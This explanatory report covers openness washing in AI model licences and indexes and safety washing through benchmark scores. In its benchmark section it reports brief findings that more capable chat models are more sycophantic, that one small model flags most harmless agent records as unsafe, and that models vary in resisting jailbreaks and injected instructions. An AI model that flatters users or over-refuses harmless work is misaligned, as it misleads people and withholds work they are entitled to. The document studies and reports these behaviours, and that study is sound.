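| Seven equal classes from A to G, like European energy labels | 3 is between 2 and 4 | F |
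| Open if it gets at least half the points | 3 is less than 7 | Closed |
| Open if the fine-tuning data is public | It is not | Closed |
| Open if the weights are public | They are | Open |
| Open if the weights have an approved licence | They do | Open |

Changing the weighting changes this model's score, but the model stays near the bottom. Classes are easier to read than percentages, though they exaggerate small differences at the boundaries. For example, a one-point difference puts scores of 3.5 and 4.5 in different classes but leaves 2.5 and 3.5 in the same one.

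The verdict on a model's openness changes completely only when it is based on a single feature. In Liesenfeld and Dingemanse's survey, almost half of the text generators counted as open when judged by weights alone, but only a handful did when judged by fine-tuning alone. They consider judging by a single feature to be one of the most effective methods of openness washing.

The weights rule is still a sensible test for a business that only wants to run a model, as long as nobody reports the result as "open source".

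### The European Open Source AI Index

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse now maintain their ratings as the European Open Source AI Index, a nonprofit website run by a small team at Radboud University in the Netherlands. It grew out of a ranking they started in July 2023. The index covers fine-tuned models whose makers call them open. According to the contributors' guide, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *main-database*, assessors judge each family of models by its latest version and largest size.

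On 27 August 2026 the European Open Source AI Index had 123 entries. YuLan, from the Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence in China, came first, followed by the Swiss model Apertus, BloomZ and OLMo. The best-known models were much lower:

- OpenAI's GPT OSS was 61st.
- DeepSeek V3.2 was 74th.
- Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 was 82nd.
- Meta's Llama 4 was 86th.
- Mistral Large 3 was 96th.
- Alibaba's Qwen was 118th.
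- Proton's assistant Lumo was last.

These rankings are approximate. Mistral Large 3 is one of twelve consecutive entries in reverse alphabetical order, so all twelve are presumably tied. Models from the same company can also rank far apart. Meta's speech recognition system was 16th, seventy places above Llama 4. Google's BERT, which Liesenfeld accused of the "original sin" of openness washing, was 31st, ahead of every model in the list above.

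The index now has twelve dimensions, down from fourteen in 2024, after dropping the software package and the API. Assessors have also become stricter about licences. In 2024 a developer could get the full point with a "responsible AI" licence, which bans certain harmful uses, but the newer criteria require licences approved by the Open Source Initiative for the whole project, including its data and training code.

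Changes like these can change a model's standing considerably even when its developer has done nothing. A hypothetical model with full points for its package and API and three points for everything else would have fallen from 5 out of 14 (36 per cent) to 3 out of 12 (25 per cent) when the European Open Source AI Index dropped those two dimensions. In late December 2025 the index had 120 entries, with DeepSeek V3.2 ranked 28th, Mistral Large 3 57th and Qwen 67th.

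Assessors also revise individual entries. Around the turn of the year, the European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* entry cited a preprint, some code and some notes on architecture, but several of the links led to material about Mistral 7B, a much smaller and older model. By April 2026 the assessors had rewritten the entry. They now found weights, an Apache 2.0 licence and a model card mostly about running the model, with nothing under the other eight dimensions, which is almost exactly what the invented company released.

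The correction was fair, but the new entry's model card link led to a card for MiniMax-M2.5, another company's model. Readers can catch errors like this only because the index publishes its evidence. Such errors are a good reason to follow the links before quoting a rank.

### The Artificial Analysis index

Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that benchmarks AI models, launched its Openness Index in December 2025. The *Openness Index Methodology* divides 18 points between availability and transparency. Availability is worth up to six points, three for access to the weights and three for their licence. Transparency is worth up to twelve, with up to three each for access to the training data, the data's licence, disclosure of the training method, and the training code. The company scores the data for initial training and for fine-tuning separately and averages the two, then converts the 18-point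 total to a scale from 0 to 100.

In early December 2026, models from the Olmo, Apertus and K2 families tied for the top score from Artificial Analysis, with 89, or 16 points out of 18. They missed the last two points because their training data came with a requirement to credit the source. OpenAI's o3, a closed model, scored 6. Its one point was for having an API, even though the API doesn't show all of the model's output.

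The two indexes largely agree on the most open models but differ more on models with open weights and little else. The invented company's release gets 21 per cent under the 2024 method but at least 33 per cent on the Artificial Analysis index, because downloadable weights under a permissive licence earn 6 of its 18 points. The Artificial Analysis specification gives Llama's licence one point instead of three, so the same files under that licence could score as low as 22 per cent. Licences affect scores much more on this index, where they decide six of the 18 points and influence three more, than on the European index, where the licence is one of twelve dimensions.

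Artificial Analysis doesn't presume that any score is the best one, since a developer may have competitive, safety or legal reasons to withhold something. A low score on either index doesn't establish openness washing unless the developer has claimed more than it released.

### Mozilla's sixteen releases

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (September 2026 edition) reviews sixteen notable open releases and finds that none came with "the data recipe the OSI definition asks for".

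It isn't clear which definition Mozilla's finding about data recipes refers to. The Open Source AI Definition of 2024 requires detailed information about training data. But the ten points that Mozilla prints beside the finding, under the name "the OSI definition", come from the older Open Source Definition for software. They include free redistribution, source code and no discrimination against fields of endeavour. None covers training data, so a model's makers could satisfy all ten as Mozilla lists them and still reveal nothing about their data. The finding therefore makes sense only under the 2024 definition, and the review can't be relied on as a full test against either standard.

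The finding also applies only to the sixteen releases that Mozilla picked. The report's introduction praises a Swiss public consortium for releasing its model's weights, data and training code. Mozilla's result, like RedMonk's, is therefore best read as describing prominent releases.

### How far to trust a score

The designers of an openness index must choose how much each dimension counts. Equal weighting is also a choice, and it gives more influence to whatever they happened to split into more parts. In the European Open Source AI Index, six of the twelve dimensions cover documentation and two cover training data. A developer that keeps its code private loses one point for the code and another for the missing documentation of it. According to the index's *Apertus* entry, that model had no preprint or peer-reviewed paper in September 2025, although its developers had already released the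 data, code and weights that such papers would describe.

People also want different things from openness, so no single set of weights can suit everyone. In *Weighting Openness Criteria Across Different AI Domains*, a guide on the index's website, Kalra (2025) points out that researchers need code and data to reproduce results, while people in creative industries care more about whose work went into the model and whether it gives them credit.

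Asking the people who will use the scores can make the choice less arbitrary. For *MusGO*, Batlle-Roca, Ibáñez-Martínez and colleagues (2025) adapted the 2024 method to models that generate music and surveyed 110 people connected with music and computing research. Respondents rated source code, training data and model weights as most relevant, so these three count double. Packages and APIs were rated lowest and became optional extras. The survey gives a basis for the weighting, but most respondents were male academics in Europe and North America. Working musicians, whose recordings may be in the training data, could well have chosen differently. Of the sixteen music models the researchers then assessed, only one was fully open about its training data. They use the total score only to rank models, and say they don't want to reduce openness to one number.

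A developer can also raise its score while disclosing little. The invented company could add a vague preprint, a few notes on its code, a sketch of the architecture and an API that requires registration. At half a point each, these would raise its score under the 2024 method from 3 to 5, as much as publishing all its training data would. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse anticipated this, and described their diagram of scoring rules as both "a manual for lobbyists" and a means to counter them. They expect companies to argue that the easiest dimensions should count most. Giving more weight to training data would help, but the surest protection is to publish the mark for each dimension, so that readers can see which points a developer earned and which it avoided.

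Finally, a model can score highly despite a restrictive licence. A model with full points on eleven of the European index's dimensions and none for its licence would score 92 per cent, even if the licence forbade all commercial use. BloomZ, a milder real example, ranks third of 123, although the licence on its weights bans some uses. The opposite mismatch is also common. The Open Source Initiative notes that half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's first edition had licences it approves, but that this doesn't mean they meet its definition of open source AI. *The Model Openness Framework* handles restrictive licences better than a points system, because such a licence can disqualify a release. Someone who wants to build on a model can apply the same rule by checking the licence before the score.

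## What do the licences of models called open allow and forbid?

Under copyright law, normally only the owner of a work may copy, change or distribute it. A licence is the owner's permission for others to do some of these things, usually on conditions, and anyone who breaks the conditions may be infringing copyright. A business may therefore be allowed to build on one model but not another, even if both are equally easy to download.

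Developers put several kinds of licence on models they call open. Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 allow nearly everything, as long as anyone who passes on copies keeps the licence text and the credits. Copyleft licences, such as the one on the Linux kernel, also require anyone who distributes a changed version to use the same terms. Creative Commons licences, which are common on datasets, were meant for creative works such as texts and pictures, and some of them forbid commercial use. Some developers write licences specifically for AI models. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) put Meta's Llama licence in this group. They note that such licences are not open source by the Open Source Initiative's standard, because they restrict how people use a model as well as how they distribute it.

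### Why an open source licence can't exclude anyone

Under the OSI's definition of open source software, a licence can't discriminate against any person, group or field of endeavour. A programmer therefore can't use an open source licence to stop weapons makers, or a particular company such as Google, from using the software.

This may seem perverse, but there are practical reasons for it. A large program can contain hundreds of components by different people. If each of them excluded the users they disapproved of, anyone putting the program together would have to check hundreds of lists, and only people whom nobody had excluded could use the result. Jewitt and colleagues describe how this could happen in AI. An application under the MIT licence might contain a model whose licence bans certain uses, and the model's developer might have trained it on a dataset whose licence bans commercial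 use. They argue that no single licence on the application could satisfy all of these terms. (This may overstate the problem, since courts have not settled whether a dataset's licence binds the models trained on it.)

The rule also means that users never have to ask permission. If a licence requires some companies to get the owner's permission, those companies are in the same position as with ordinary proprietary software, even if the owner readily grants it.

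### Meta's Llama licences

Meta has released the Llama models since 2023 and has repeatedly called them open source. The *Llama 3.2 Community License* requires users to keep an attribution notice with every copy they distribute and to follow a separate acceptable use policy. A company must also request a licence from Meta if it and its affiliates had more than 700 million monthly active users in the month before Llama 3.2 came out.

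Meta counts the users only once, at release. A start-up that later grows to a billion users can keep using Llama 3.2 under the standard licence, but a company that was already that large needs Meta's approval to start, so the clause in effect singles out Meta's biggest rivals without naming them.

Other restrictions have changed from version to version. The Llama 2 licence barred people from using the model's output to improve any other large language model. With Llama 3.1, Meta dropped this ban but required anyone who distributed a model trained on Llama's output to begin its name with "Llama". In the acceptable use policy for Llama 3.2, Meta denied people living in the European Union and companies based there the rights to the models that handle images, but they could still use other companies' products that contained these models.

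The OSI objected to the licence in 2023 and again in 2025, in a post titled "Meta's LLaMa License Is Still Not Open Source". According to *Open AI in the Wild*, critics say the limits on use and the exclusion of competitors violate open source standards and serve as an anti-competitive strategy.

The OSI's definition, the Model Openness Framework and the G7's open source tiers all rule out a licence that excludes particular users. They differ on which files a developer must release, and the OSI and the G7 differ on training data in particular. Meta's position that there is no single definition of open source AI therefore has some merit for training data, but it is a poor defence of the licence. Meta had heard the objection to its licence by 2023 and still announced Llama 3 as open source in April 2024. Unless "open source" can mean whatever a developer wants, this is openness washing in the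 sense of keeping a claim after learning that it overstates the facts.

### Muse Spark Open

On 15 October 2026 Meta released the weights of a much larger model, Muse Spark Open, built for coding and for carrying out long tasks by itself. The model had been proprietary since April. This time Meta called the model "open-weight", not open source. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) uses that term throughout, and says the model's new licence has "limited commercial terms, which allow many developers to use the model for free".

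Riley (2026) describes the licence terms in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*. Developers can adapt the model or include it in their own software for free. A company that sells the model as a hosted service, running it on its own machines for customers to use over the internet, needs a separate agreement with Meta once its gross revenue passes $20 million over 12 months. Products built on the model must carry the label "Built with Muse Spark Open", and the licence bans military and critical infrastructure uses.

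Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, instead gives the threshold as $20 million per month across a company's entire business. A hosting company that takes in $5 million a month, or $60 million a year, would need an agreement on Riley's account but not on Lambert's. Riley's version looks more likely, because Moonshot, a Chinese developer, put almost the same 12-month rule in the licence for its Kimi K3 model in July. Some earlier licences did use a monthly figure of $20 million, so the two would be easy to confuse. A company near either threshold should check the licence itself.

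The programmer Willison (2026) collects licences of this kind on a blog, under the tag "janky-licenses". Several developers have now written rules that depend on a company's size:

| Model | Developer | Rule for larger companies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | Meta | Must request a licence if they had over 700 million monthly users just before release |
| Devstral 2 | Mistral | Get no rights at all if their revenue in the preceding month was over $20 million |
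| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | Need an agreement before any commercial use if they sell access to models and had revenue over $20 million in any 12 months |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta | Need an agreement if they sell access to the model and had revenue over $20 million in 12 months (per month, according to Lambert) |

Mistral's rule is the strictest of these. A large hospital group couldn't use Devstral 2 even to fix its own software, whereas Lambert says that Meta's licence permits internal research and applications. Mistral also called its licence "modified MIT", which is more misleading than calling a model "Open", because programmers know MIT as a licence that lets anybody use the software, and Mistral's version doesn't. Moonshot had also used "modified MIT" for an earlier model's licence, which only required large companies to display the model's name, but it stopped using the term for K3.

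Whether a product named "Open" with a licence like this one is a case of openness washing depends partly on what "open-weight" means. Meta's description is accurate in the everyday sense, since anyone can download the weights. It is wrong in the G7's terms, because the limits on commercial users make the model "weights available". But the G7's vocabulary is nonbinding and was less than five months old when Meta made its announcement, and most of the industry still uses the looser sense. Willison gives Moonshot credit for consistently calling K3 "open weight" and never "open source", and it would be odd to praise Moonshot for this but condemn Meta for doing the same.

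The G7's minimum rule, that developers state what is available and whether restrictions apply, is a fairer test because a developer can meet it whatever words it uses. Meta's announcement arguably passes, since it says that Meta is releasing the weights and mentions commercial terms. But readers have to go to the licence to learn about the revenue threshold, the compulsory label and the military ban, which the announcement could have covered in one more sentence.

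Meta's choice of words matters more because it uses "open-weight" for models under two quite different licences. Its smaller Muse Glimmer model came out under Apache 2.0, according to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*. Under the G7's definition, Glimmer is "open weights" but Muse Spark Open is not, despite its name. The claim that Muse Spark Open is the "most capable US open-weight model" therefore depends on a looser definition.

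The most doubtful sentence in the announcement is Meta's explanation that it is sharing its work "because we want everyone to have access to the best models". Meta shared a version of its August model, but Lambert notes that the company had unveiled two stronger closed models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, a few days earlier.

The charge of washing is much weaker here than for Llama, because Meta has stopped making the claim that was plainly false, though others may still make it. Constellation Research reported that the larger model would "go open source", although it wrote in the next paragraph that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, had promised an "open weight version". The reporter seems to have introduced the term "open source", whereas Wired and Fortune were repeating Meta's own label when they used it for Llama 3.

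### Limits meant to prevent harm

Some restrictions have purposes other than protecting a developer's revenue. Responsible AI Licences, known as RAILs, take the form of an open source licence and add a list of banned uses, such as surveillance or generating misinformation. Anyone who passes on the model, or a fine-tuned version of it, must pass on the bans as well. The collaboration that built BLOOM wrote a RAIL for the model.

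A commercial limit depends on who the user is or how much money they make, while a harm-based limit depends on what they do. Mistral's revenue rule allows a fraudster with little revenue to use Devstral 2 but excludes a hospital group whose revenue exceeds the threshold. A RAIL that bans fraud would exclude the fraudster and allow the hospital group. Meta's licences for Llama and Muse Spark Open contain both kinds of limit, so defenders can accurately cite the military ban and critics can accurately cite the revenue threshold.

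The OSI's definition excludes both kinds of licence, and the G7 puts both in "weights available". These classifications are right, and BloomZ's makers were as mistaken about their licence as Meta was about Llama's when they called their models open source. But the two releases are not equally bad, because a ban on surveillance gives the developer no obvious commercial advantage, and BloomZ's makers published far more of their work than Meta did.

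It is unclear whether harm-based limits prevent much harm. A company with a legal department will probably obey them, but someone already willing to commit fraud is unlikely to be put off by a licence. Jewitt and colleagues cite the legal scholars Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley, who argue that many restrictions in AI terms of use are legally fragile compared with conditions in the licence text. Lambert expects many companies to ignore the Muse licence and Meta to pursue only egregious violations. He says almost nobody complied with Meta's earlier demand for a "Built with" label on products that use Llama. If a large developer can't get honest companies to display a label, it would be safety washing to offer a list of banned uses as strong evidence that a model won't cause harm.

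### Permissive labels with no licence attached

Meta publishes its licence terms, so readers can check them, but Jewitt and colleagues found that the licence text is missing for most models with a permissive label. They call this "permissive washing", labelling a model or dataset as free to use while omitting the legal documents the label depends on.

Jewitt and colleagues started with the 1.9 million models on Hugging Face in August 2025 and kept those that at least one person had "liked", together with the models these were based on. They traced which datasets the developers had listed as training data, and which programs on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, loaded each model. This gave them 124,278 chains running from a dataset through a model to an application. In 28,724 of the chains, the dataset, model and application were all labelled with a permissive licence (MIT, Apache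 2.0 or the similar BSD-3-Clause). They used a scanning program to check everything in these chains for at least 90 per cent of the licence's text and for a copyright notice.

| | Number audited | Has licence text | Has copyright notice | Has both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Applications | 16,408 | 91.9% | 76.4% | 74.2% |

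So 95.8 per cent of the models lacked the text of the licence they advertised. The best-known publishers did no better. Only seven of 462 models and datasets from fifteen of the most-followed verified organisations had both the text and a notice. The scanner may have missed some text in files with unusual names, but not enough to explain these figures.

The audit doesn't show that anyone meant to deceive. Jewitt and colleagues say they went by the labels and did not infer intent, although they also describe permissive washing as using labels "to mask" undocumented material, which suggests an intent they did not establish. Only about 5 per cent of the audited models and datasets from Ai2, the institute that makes Olmo, came with the licence text. This is good evidence against a motive to deceive, because Ai2 gives away nearly everything and has no reason to hide a standard document that anyone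 can find online.

Jewitt and colleagues have a better explanation based on the design of the websites. On GitHub, programmers expect a licence file at the top of every project. On Hugging Face, developers enter the licence's name in the header of the model's description, and the site displays it as a label. Hugging Face's policy calls for a licence file too, but the site doesn't enforce this. Most of these developers have probably never noticed that anything is missing, so "washing" is a harsh word for the omission.

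The legal risk is harder to judge. Jewitt and colleagues, who say they aren't lawyers, argue that without the licence text it is unclear what the developer has permitted. In the worst case, ordinary copyright would apply and only the owner could use the model. This seems unlikely to happen often, because a developer who had labelled a model "MIT" for years would struggle to persuade a court that people who relied on the label were infringing. The risk is greater when the person who uploaded the model didn't own all of it, because the real owner never promised anything.

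The audit also checked whether applications kept the copyright notices of the models they used, where those notices existed. Of 2,104 links between a properly documented model and an application that used it, only 121 (5.75 per cent) preserved the model's notice. Jewitt and colleagues treat the rest as probable breaches, and cite court cases in which owners enforced the conditions of open source licences. But permissive licences require people to include the notice when they distribute copies. The audit identified applications by finding code that loads a model, and such code often contains only the model's name, which the user's computer uses to download the model from Hugging Face. Such an application distributes no copy of the weights, so its makers may not have had to include the notice.

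Permissive washing is therefore almost the opposite of the problem with Llama, which Meta called open source although its detailed licence restricts people. Most of the developers in this audit offered nearly unlimited rights but forgot to include a necessary file, which they could add in a few minutes. To fix its own problem, Meta would have to give up control over its competitors.

### Do the people who use these models mind?

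The people who download and run models probably have the most reason to complain about misleading labels. *Open AI in the Wild* examined 134 heavily discussed posts from March 2023 to January 2025, along with many of the replies, on r/LocalLLaMA, a forum for these users. Some members are purists about the term "open source", but they disagree about what it requires. Some of these purists want the data and code needed to rebuild a model from scratch. Others compare weights to the icons in a program, which open source licences have never required anyone to release, and conclude that open code for running the model is enough.

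Other members are pragmatists, who care about what they can do with a release. Running a model at home keeps their data private, which matters to one member who uses models in therapy. It also prevents a supplier from changing the model without warning and breaking their work. One member calculated that processing eight billion tokens (fragments of text) at home cost $20 in electricity, compared with $400 from the cheapest online service. Pragmatists point out that individuals, and even typical businesses, are unlikely to come close to the commercial limits in restrictive licences. One asked the others to be "at least a bit more grateful" to Meta, saying they would have half as many interesting projects without its models.

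This is good evidence that partly open models are useful and that not everyone who uses them has been fooled. The members know what is missing and use the models anyway. They also know that Meta has commercial motives for releasing its models, and mostly don't mind as long as they benefit too.

It is a much weaker answer to the charge of openness washing. A model can be useful and still have a false label, and nobody would have had fewer projects if Meta had called Llama "open-weight" from the start. The members are also unusually well informed and can read a licence and argue about it, while a legislator deciding whether to exempt open source models from a rule may have only the label to rely on. Hobbyists have little reason to object to a clause aimed at large competitors, so their lack of concern is weak evidence about whether the clause is fair to the companies it excludes.

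The pragmatists' argument about thresholds may also be getting weaker. The posts in the study end in January 2025, before Moonshot and Meta wrote the hosting rules for Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open, and the newest models are too big for most home computers. Meta's desktop demonstration of Muse Spark Open used two high-end Apple computers with about a terabyte of memory between them. Most people who want to use a model of that size will have to rent it from a hosting company, and the larger hosting companies need Meta's agreement. That clause applies only to companies that earn $20 million from Muse Spark Open, which no hobbyist will, but it may well raise the price hobbyists pay to use the model.

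## Do better scores on safety benchmarks show that a model is safer?

A reader can check most claims of openness against a licence and a list of files, but developers often support claims of safety with test scores. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), major AI companies often publish safety benchmark results with a new model and present them as signs of progress. One such benchmark tests models with questions about popular misconceptions, and another measures how often they refuse to help with crimes.

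In 2024, Richard Ren and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, examined what safety benchmark scores show. Their paper, *Safetywashing*, has the same title as Scholl's post and gave "safety washing" its narrower sense of reporting a gain in general ability as a gain in safety. Larger models trained on more text do better on nearly every test of knowledge and reasoning. If scores on a safety benchmark rise for the same reason, a developer can raise its score just by building the larger model it already planned to build.

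Ren and colleagues compare this with ordinary computing, where engineers can easily tell a faster machine from a more secure one. If they couldn't, a company might present extra speed as security research. Ren and colleagues think safety research should improve safety beyond what greater ability brings by itself, which they call differential safety progress. Companies that want to look responsible have a reason to present gains in ability as gains in safety, and so do researchers applying for safety grants. Some work passes for safety research mainly because a safety team did it.

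### How to measure the link with ability

Ren and colleagues first needed a number for each model's general ability. They collected scores for 26 chat models, from developers such as Meta, Mistral and Alibaba, on twelve ability benchmarks covering areas such as school mathematics, medical exam questions and common sense. (They analysed 27 base models separately.) They rescaled the scores on each benchmark to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that benchmarks with widely spread scores wouldn't count for more than the others.

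They then applied principal component analysis, a standard way of compressing many related columns into a few. The method uses a list of twelve weights, *w*, one per benchmark, whose squares add up to 1. Multiplying each of a model's scores in the rescaled table, *B*, by the matching weight and adding up the results gives one number for that model. The first principal component is the choice of *w* that spreads these numbers out as much as possible, and a model's number under that choice is its capabilities score. Models that do well on one ability benchmark usually do well on the others, so this single score accounted for 70.8 per cent of the variation among the chat models. Mixtral 8x22B scored highest at 4.85 and the smallest Qwen 1.5 model scored lowest at −7.56, where 0 is average.

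Finally, they compared the capabilities scores with the scores on each safety benchmark, reversing the latter where necessary so that higher always meant safer. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the models. If *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks, then, when there are no ties,

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) ÷ (*n* × (*n*² − 1)).

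The result is 1 if the two orders are the same and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Suppose five models take two safety tests, X and Y, and rank 1 is the lowest score.

| Model | Ability rank | Rank on X | *d*² for X | Rank on Y | *d*² for Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 9 |
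| Sum | | | 2 | | 26 |

The correlation is 1 − 12 ÷ 120 = 0.9 for X and 1 − 156 ÷ 120 = −0.3 for Y. A developer that builds a more capable sixth model can therefore expect a good score on X without trying for one, but has no such reason to expect a good score on Y.

Five models are too few to establish much. Randomly shuffling the safety ranks would give a correlation of −0.3 or lower about a third of the time, but 0.9 or higher only about one time in 24.

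Ren and colleagues also correlated each benchmark with training compute (the amount of arithmetic used to train a model), which they could find or estimate for 21 of the chat models. For the benchmarks most closely linked to ability, the correlations barely changed. The results therefore don't depend much on which twelve ability benchmarks they chose.

### Which benchmarks follow ability

Tests meant to measure the same thing give a sense of what counts as a high correlation. Scores on the mathematics parts of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at about 0.82. The twelve ability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average. Ren and colleagues treat anything below 0.4 as low.

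By their count, around half of the safety benchmarks followed ability closely. These are some of the results for chat models:

| What a high score is supposed to mean | Benchmark | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| Understands long passages (used in research on supervising very able AI) | QuALITY | 0.89 |
| Recognises everyday right and wrong | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoids popular misconceptions | TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 0.81 |
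| Gives answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| Resists jailbreaks written by people | HarmBench, human jailbreaks | −0.31 |
| Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP, biosecurity | −0.88 |

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model answer a request it was trained to refuse. Resistance to jailbreaks is part of adversarial robustness, a field that also includes older benchmarks made up of sentences written to confuse models. Scores on one of these, ANLI, had a correlation of 0.82 with general capabilities. A company could therefore report better "robustness" after training a larger model, even if that model was no harder to jailbreak than the last one.

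Ren and colleagues tentatively suggest that the results for ethics differ because some benchmarks test what a model knows and others test what it does. More capable models were better at recognising wrongdoing in the ETHICS benchmark, but they were also more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. The researchers warn against using this distinction to guess how an untested benchmark's scores would correlate with capability.

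Sometimes the problem is the scoring formula. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given with 70 per cent confidence are right 70 per cent of the time. A common measure, the Brier score, adds the squared gap between confidence and accuracy to a term that shrinks as accuracy approaches 100 per cent. Suppose one model is right 60 per cent of the time and always gives 60 per cent confidence, while another is right 90 per cent of the time and always gives 90 per cent. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and the second has 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Lower is better, so the second model looks better calibrated only because it is more accurate. Across the chat models, results on the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a measure that uses only the gap.

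Ren and colleagues' most specific charge concerns BBQ, a benchmark for social bias. Some of its questions are ambiguous, meaning the text doesn't settle the answer, and a biased model may fall back on a stereotype. BBQ's creators present the "disambiguated" questions as a comparison for these. Their text gives the answer, so a model mostly needs to read carefully, and scores on them correlated with ability at 0.77. Ren and colleagues say that Google DeepMind nonetheless reported the disambiguated scores as a safety measure for its Gemma models. They call this a mistake and offer no evidence that Google meant to mislead anyone.

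They recommend that people who create a safety benchmark publish how closely its scores correlate with models' ability, and look for safety properties that don't improve automatically as models become more able. They also recommend that developers claim improved safety only for gains beyond what greater ability would have brought anyway.

### What a correlation leaves open

Benchmark scores can rise closely with a model's general ability and still measure something important. If a model stops repeating a false belief about medicines, it is safer for a patient who asks about them, whatever the reason for the change. Ren and colleagues accept this, and conclude that safety researchers should work on other problems, since larger models will probably fix this one. A higher TruthfulQA score can therefore support the claim that a model is safer in one respect, but it doesn't show that the developer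 has made progress through safety work. Nor does it show that the model is safer overall, because a more capable model may also know more about biological weapons.

A correlation across many models also doesn't show what caused a particular gain. Suppose a developer gives a finished model extra training against misconceptions, and its TruthfulQA score rises by ten points while its scores in mathematics and general knowledge stay the same. General ability is then a poor explanation for the rise, even if it correlates strongly with TruthfulQA scores across models. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will keep making such controlled comparisons. They say that earlier research on how well image models cope with damaged pictures proposed measures that controlled for ability, but later work drifted away from them. That is a reason to ask a developer for ability scores from before and after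 the safety training, not to dismiss a gain reported with those scores.

The size of the gain matters too, and a rank correlation doesn't measure it. If five models score 70.1, 70.2, 70.3, 70.4 and 70.5 in order of ability, the correlation is a perfect 1, but the best model beats the worst by only 0.4 points, too small a gain to make an impressive announcement. Ren and colleagues therefore say that a benchmark lends itself to safety washing when it has both a high correlation and a steep slope, meaning that scores rise a lot as ability rises. The same caution applies to negative correlations. On MACHIAVELLI, which tests whether models seek power and cause harm in text adventure games, the correlation was −0.50, but scores hardly differed between models.

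A low correlation with general capabilities is weak evidence that a safety benchmark is good. A benchmark that gave every model a random score would have a correlation near zero, and so might one that measured something unrelated to safety, such as how often a model wished the user a nice day. Ren and colleagues say that a low correlation doesn't necessarily reflect a benchmark's quality. Their advice to design benchmarks with low correlations needs some care, because a designer could follow it by making a test unreliable.

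Negative correlations can mislead in a different way. WMDP tests dangerous knowledge and treats wrong answers as a sign of safety, so a tiny model that knows almost nothing gets an excellent safety score. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) makes a related point about GPT-5, which people may judge less safe than the primitive GPT-2 because it can produce outputs, such as weapon designs, that GPT-2 can't. Yet OpenAI may have done far more safety work on GPT-5. A falling score on such a test shows that there is more danger to manage, but it doesn't show that the developer has neglected safety.

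It is also unclear how far the 2024 figures apply to the leading models of 2026. All 26 chat models had downloadable weights, eight came from the Qwen 1.5 series, and the largest had several hundred times as many parameters as the smallest. These models differ enormously in ability, so ability may well determine their ranking on safety benchmarks. Among a few leading models with similar ability, differences in safety training might matter more.

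The study contains some evidence that training can change the relationship between capability and safety scores. Among base models, which have not been fine-tuned, more capable models tended to do worse on the human jailbreaks test, with a correlation of −0.79. Among chat models the correlation was only −0.31, so fine-tuning seems to have weakened the link considerably.

### Newer models and newer tests

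*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a repeat of the study on newer models, though it is smaller. It examines four benchmarks for agents, which are models that use tools and carry out tasks by themselves, on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. It measures ability more simply, by averaging scores on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, and GPQA, a graduate-level science exam.

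One of the four benchmarks, R-Judge, gives a model records of what an agent did and asks whether each record is unsafe. Its official score correlated with MMLU at 0.76, but the correlation fell to 0.16 when Wang and colleagues counted only the harmless records that a model correctly cleared. Whether R-Judge appears to measure general ability rather than safety therefore depends on how it is scored. Ren and colleagues report a similar case in their appendix. When chat models wrote their own answers to TruthfulQA and a judge marked only whether these were true, the correlation was 0.33. It rose to 0.73 when the answers also had to be informative, which excludes replies such as "I have no comment" that are true but tell the user nothing.

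R-Judge's official score has a worse flaw, because a program can beat some real models by answering "unsafe" every time. The score is an F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe records that a model flags with the share of the records it flags that are unsafe. In R-Judge, 52.7 per cent of the records are unsafe. A program that flags every record therefore catches all the unsafe ones, and 52.7 per cent of its flags are correct, which gives it an F1 score of 2 × 0.527 ÷ 1.527 = 0.69. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent.

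Wang and colleagues also found that the same 18 models ranked quite differently on three of the benchmarks. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, came first on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks. It came second to last on InjecAgent, which tests whether agents resist malicious instructions hidden in material they read. On R-Judge, it flagged 96 per cent of the harmless records as unsafe.

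Its first place on AgentHarm may not show that it is safe either. The score depends on how much of a harmful task the agent completes and ignores whether it refused, so an agent that tries to commit fraud but lacks the ability can score as well as one that refuses. Wang and colleagues don't think the disagreement between benchmarks makes any of them invalid, since each tests different behaviour. But the same model can look very safe on one benchmark and quite unsafe on another, so a developer that reports only its best result can make the model look safer than the full results would.

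Even safety benchmarks with the same label often rank models differently. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that those for a given ability ranked models in similar orders. Benchmarks for refusal, for detecting unsafe content and for bias often didn't, and their correlations were frequently near zero or negative. A word like "bias" covers several things, so the people who made the benchmarks aren't necessarily at fault. But readers learn little from "our model scores highly on bias" until the developer names the benchmark.

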